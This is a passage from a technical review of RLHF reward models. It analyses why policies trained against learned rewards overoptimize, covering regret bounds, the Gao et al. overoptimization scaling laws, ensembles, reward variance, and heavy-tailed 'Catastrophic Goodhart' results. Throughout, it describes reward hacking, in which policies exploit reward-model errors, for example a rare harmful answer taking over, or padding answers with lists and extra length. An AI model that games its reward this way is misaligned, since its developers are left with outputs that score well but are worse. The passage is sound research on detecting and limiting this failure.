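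The experiments test the algorithms rather than these assumptions. Saxena and colleagues used 500 scripted comparisons per run, and their method obtained more reward than the 2025 penalty method on two simulated bodies. Zhang and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter language model, but their upper problem was to choose the mixture of training data and involved no reward model.

Zeng and colleagues ran the experiment closest to RLHF. They trained a four-layer transformer to write cheerful tweets, using another small transformer as the reward model and a rule-based sentiment score in place of human raters. Their method scored better than standard RLHF, in which the reward model learned only from the original policy's answers. They also tested a method that alternates updates on fresh answers but drops the response term, and report that it can get stuck at worse solutions. This second comparison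 is fairer, because part of the advantage over standard RLHF could come from fresh data alone. Neither of their theorems applies to the experiment, because it had no entropy bonus.

### A stationary point need not have a high true reward

The nested objective measures how well the reward model predicts comparisons, not how good the answers are. In the length example, this makes its exact solution worse than the fixed point of the ordinary cycle, which also maximises the true reward minus the KL penalty:

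| | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length at the cycle's fixed point | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Mean length at the nested optimum | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

At β = 0.05, the policy at the fixed point gains 0.044 in true reward over the reference policy, compared with 0.032 at the nested optimum. Full refits oscillate more and more widely at this β, but small alternating updates without the response term settle at the fixed point.

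The cause is the noise in people's choices. The expected loss includes the entropy of those choices, which is constant on fixed data but depends on the policy in the nested problem. Shorter answers lie further from the peak of the true reward, so differences in length matter more among them and people agree more often. This makes comparisons of short answers easier to predict, so the nested gradient favours a reward that keeps answers short. The tweet experiment could not reveal this effect because its simulated rater was perfectly consistent.

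Without the entropy, the nested objective in the length example becomes

¼·(w − 0.1·(1 − m))² + a constant,

and its minimum is exactly the cycle's fixed point. Developers cannot compute the entropy from one label per pair, but two independent labels would be enough to remove its effect. If each label is 1 when the first answer wins and 0 otherwise, and q is the predicted probability, the product (first label − q)·(second label − q) averages to the squared error of q, with no contribution from label noise. Minimising that product would remove the reason to prefer pairs on which people agree. It would still favour answers that the reward model happens to predict well, whether or not they are good.

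## Does a converged reward model prevent reward hacking?

A converged reward model does not prevent reward hacking. It can be accurate on the kinds of answers that people compared and still badly overrate a few others, and policy training pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers, including the overrated ones. In simulations, more data and larger reward models delay the point at which true reward starts to fall, and moderate policy training often stops before that point.

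### Low average error, high regret

Lukas Fluri and colleagues, whose paper *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* appeared in 2025, prove how little a low average error guarantees. They use three definitions:

- The error of a reward model is its average distance from the true reward over the training distribution, divided by the range of the true reward.
- The regret of a policy is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy, as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies. It runs from 0 to 1.
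- A data distribution is safe, for an error ε and a regret limit ρ, if every reward model with error at most ε leads to a policy with regret below ρ.

For a single prompt, a low enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1 and the policy picks the answer the reward model scores highest. If that answer is ρ worse than the best one, the reward model's errors on the two answers must add up to at least ρ. The average weights each error by the answer's probability in the data, so it is at least ρ times the probability of the rarest answer. Any smaller average error therefore guarantees a regret below ρ. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar bound for sequences of actions and show that it is tight up to a factor of √2.

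For a language model, the required error is far too small to achieve. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers, so the least likely one has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷. Keeping regret below 0.1 would then require an error below 10⁻⁴⁸.

At any error that developers can reach, many data distributions are unsafe, meaning that a reward model can achieve that error and still favor a policy with high regret. Suppose a policy with regret of at least ρ uses only answers that together make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can give those answers the top score, score everything else correctly and still have an error below ε. If there are at least 1/ε such policies and they share no answers, no data distribution is safe, because none can cover them all. For ε = 0.01, a hundred distinct styles of harmful answer would be enough. One style in Fluri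 and colleagues' example replaces every space with a cat emoji.

If the policy is regularised with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, a small enough reward-model error guarantees only that the trained policy has less regret than the reference. At a fixed error, the data distribution is still unsafe if the worst answers are rare enough, including for the Bradley–Terry model with a KL penalty. If all other answers score 0, an answer with reference probability p needs a score of only about β·log(1/p) to receive half of the trained policy's probability. Scoring it that much too high adds p·β·log(1/p) to the average error. For β = 1 and p = 0.001, the score is 6.9 and the added error is 0.007. For p = 10^(−6), the score doubles but the added error falls to 0.000014.

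These are worst-case results. Fluri and colleagues do not estimate how likely training is to produce such a reward model, and they call their results only weak evidence that current alignment methods are too immature for high-stakes use.

### A rare answer takes over

Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer 50% of the time, an ordinary one 49.9% and a harmful one 0.1%. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −5. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the harmful answer 5. Its average error is only 0.01, and it correctly ranks 99.6% of the pairs of different answers that the reference policy produces. The formula for the ideal policy gives:

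| KL coefficient β | Good answer | Harmful answer | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 52% | 0.2% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.9% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 68% | 7.4% | 1.05 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 84% | 4.34 | −4.06 |

The learned reward increases with each row of the table, but the true reward peaks near β = 2 and then falls sharply. More comparisons could correct the error, but only about one pair in 500 contains the harmful answer.

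### The founding measurement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same rise and fall in neural networks in 2022. Their gold model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each small model, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

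Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting score at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting score at 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

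Larger reward models had a smaller b, while a hardly changed under reinforcement learning. In that setting, small changes in b have a large effect on the peak. If a/b were 3, lowering b by a quarter would move the peak from a KL divergence of about 55 to about 400 and double its height.

More data also helped, but reward models of every size stayed near chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training for four epochs instead of one left the gold score unchanged, whereas one epoch on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss were equally robust, regardless of their size and the amount of data used to train them. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

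Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike the training data, such as those padded far beyond the lengths in it. Random error alone would not explain the fall. If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent normal noise of equal variance, then on average half of any gain in learned reward is a gain in true reward, so the true reward keeps rising.

### What later studies revised

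The general pattern has held up better than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The curve fit well, but a quadratic in d fit about as well. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and co-authors in which the true reward can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the reward model's errors.

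The main revision concerns data, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in true reward grows like √min(log M, K). In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two limits then apply:

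- However good the reward model is, a policy within the KL limit gains at most σ√(2K).
- M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of 2M answers, which gains at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2M)).

Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the second limit by only 11%, and raises the KL divergence up to which optimization is worthwhile by about 2.3. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97–99% of the variation in the gold score.

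The good fit is surprising, because if rewards are independent, nothing learned about one answer generalises to another. The law also describes a ceiling, which explains why true reward levels off but not why it falls.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that generate their judgements as text. Larger judges and larger policies were both associated with higher gold scores. However, the analysis fits six coefficients to 16 configurations, so it cannot establish a general law.

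### Ensembles

Reward models that agree on test data can disagree about the policy's answers. For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each five times on the same preferences. The largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. They agreed even less as a policy was trained on one of them, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

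An ensemble uses this disagreement. In the three-answer example, if one of five reward models scores the harmful answer 5 and the other four score it −5, the mean is −3 and the policy avoids it. If all five score it 5, the mean and the minimum are both 5, so neither helps.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested five-member ensembles with a gold model and, in some runs, 25% of the labels flipped. They combined the members' scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With up to 12,500 samples per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In these sampling runs, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no reward hacking, but the mean did when labels were noisy. Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty needed a KL coefficient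 of 0.01 to prevent hacking. A single reward model needed 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human labels for two of their three tasks, reached a less optimistic conclusion. In best-of-n sampling for summaries, judged by a larger reward model, the win rates over the starting policy were:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
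| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

When reinforcement learning used reward-model ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds, the first judge's scores rarely fell. A second judge, which was not trained on the same preference data, detected more hacking.

The remaining failures came from errors that all members of the ensemble shared. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the helpfulness data, but roughly 50% of the answers from a policy trained on the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length. Reward models trained on the same preferences can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their agreement then looks like confidence. Simulated labels may understate this problem because they leave out biases that human annotators share.

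Newer evaluators have not eliminated reward hacking. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), language models judged a policy's solutions to school mathematics problems. Using several judges made training smoother, but accuracy still fell late in training while the judges' reward kept rising.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A policy's true reward can also stall without reward hacking. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) shows that an accurate reward model trains a policy slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy usually produces.

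Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, or logit, for each answer, and turns these numbers into probabilities. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the logit of answer y is

π(y)·(r(y) − average reward).

With two equally likely answers and a reward gap of 1, the derivative for the better one is 0.25. With a gap of 0.01 it is 0.0025, so the policy at first learns a hundred times more slowly, even though the ranking is equally correct. Rescaling the rewards would fix this example, but it would not help if the reward model gave widely different scores to answers the policy rarely produces and nearly equal scores to the likely ones.

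Razin and colleagues prove for language models in general that the time needed for a given improvement is at least of order V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the learned reward over the starting policy's answers. If the variance is a thousand times lower, this lower bound is ten times higher. They also construct a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and an almost entirely inaccurate one that makes training fast because it scores one good answer much higher than all the others.

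Their main experiment trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, with another reward model as the true reward. All rewards were on a common scale:

| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Fitted to other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
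| True reward with compressed gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training with one fitted reward model worked better than training with the true reward. Over longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner with fitted models and sometimes fell. High variance therefore speeds up training toward outputs the reward model scores highly, but accuracy still determines whether those outputs also earn a high true reward. In best-of-n sampling, where only the ranking matters, a perfectly accurate model is always optimal.

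Two other results fit this account. *EditScore* (2025) trained reward models for image editing on labels from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1 labels was slightly less accurate but gave more varied scores, and the policy trained with it scored slightly higher (6.38 versus 6.29, as rated by GPT-4.1). Malik and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-n performance well, but that results after reinforcement learning also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family.

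Some reward-model errors help training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that training can stall for an arbitrarily long time on a mediocre answer that the policy already gives often. A reward model that wrongly scores this answer low lets the policy move on to better ones.

### When a KL penalty cannot help

The KL penalty limits reward hacking only if very high scores are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). With such rewards, a policy can reach any average learned reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

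The policy in their proof produces a score above t with probability proportional to 1/t and otherwise behaves like the reference. With probability exactly 1/t, the high scores add at least 1 to the average learned reward, and the KL divergence is:

| Threshold t | Heavy tail, probability t^(−3) | Exponential tail, probability e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

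With the heavy tail, the penalty shrinks relative to the reward gained as hacking gets more extreme, so no β is large enough to prevent it. The ideal policy doesn't exist either, because Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, is infinite. If the true reward has a light tail, a policy that hacks in this way gets no more true reward than the reference policy. The penalty fails in a similar way in the three-armed example, where one unlucky label sends a score to infinity.

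Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error has a light tail and is independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. For tails lighter than exponential, this follows from the formula for the optimal policy. If the learned reward is V + X, where V is the true reward and X the error, the formula contains the factor exp((V + X)/β), which equals exp(V/β)·exp(X/β). Since X is independent of V, the second part doesn't affect how V is distributed, so the policy achieves the same true reward as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β.

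Independence is the weak point. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of true reward but varies only where the true reward lies between −1 and 1. Under strong selection, the highest scores come almost entirely from that range, so the true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but within the range a higher true reward still makes a high score more likely.)

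The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails. They searched for high-scoring token sequences and found some so improbable that producing one in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13, yet raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They conclude that the hacking Gao and colleagues measured probably came from errors that depend on the true reward. When tails are heavy, bounding the reward prevents the problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily, also keeps the learned reward finite for a broad class of tails.

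### When a small error is enough

If the training data cover the policy's answers well, a small average error on the data guarantees a small average error on those answers. Specifically, if the policy gives no answer more than C times as often as the data contain it, the reward model's average error on the policy's answers is at most C times its average error on the data. When the data come from the reference policy, C is at most n under best-of-n sampling, and at most e^(G/β) under a KL penalty of weight β, where G is the range of the reward model's scores. For G = 2, the KL limit is about 7.4 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.2. Higuchi and colleagues' bound also gets worse as the penalty weakens, because of the same amplification.

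In the three-answer example, where the average error is 0.01, best-of-16 sampling overstates the true reward by 0.159, just under the maximum possible 0.16. The true reward falls from 0.95 at n = 8 to 0.90 at n = 16 and −2.8 at n = 1,000. Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers, as in the repeated cycle, keeps C small as the policy changes.

Short training also protects against reward hacking, because the policy gradient weights each answer's influence by its current probability. Shang and colleagues prove that if the reward model is wrong only about sufficiently improbable answers, then for a limited time the policy stays close to one trained on the true reward. The guarantee is conservative, since with features of length 1, the maximum probability allowed for those answers shrinks by a factor of 22,000 per unit of training time.

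The three-answer example does far better than that. With gradient flow on three free logits and no KL penalty, the good answer reaches 90% probability after about 7 units of time and 99% after about 54. The harmful answer takes over only after about 2,600 units, and for most of that time its probability is below 0.1%, so a developer who inspected a few hundred samples would probably not see it.
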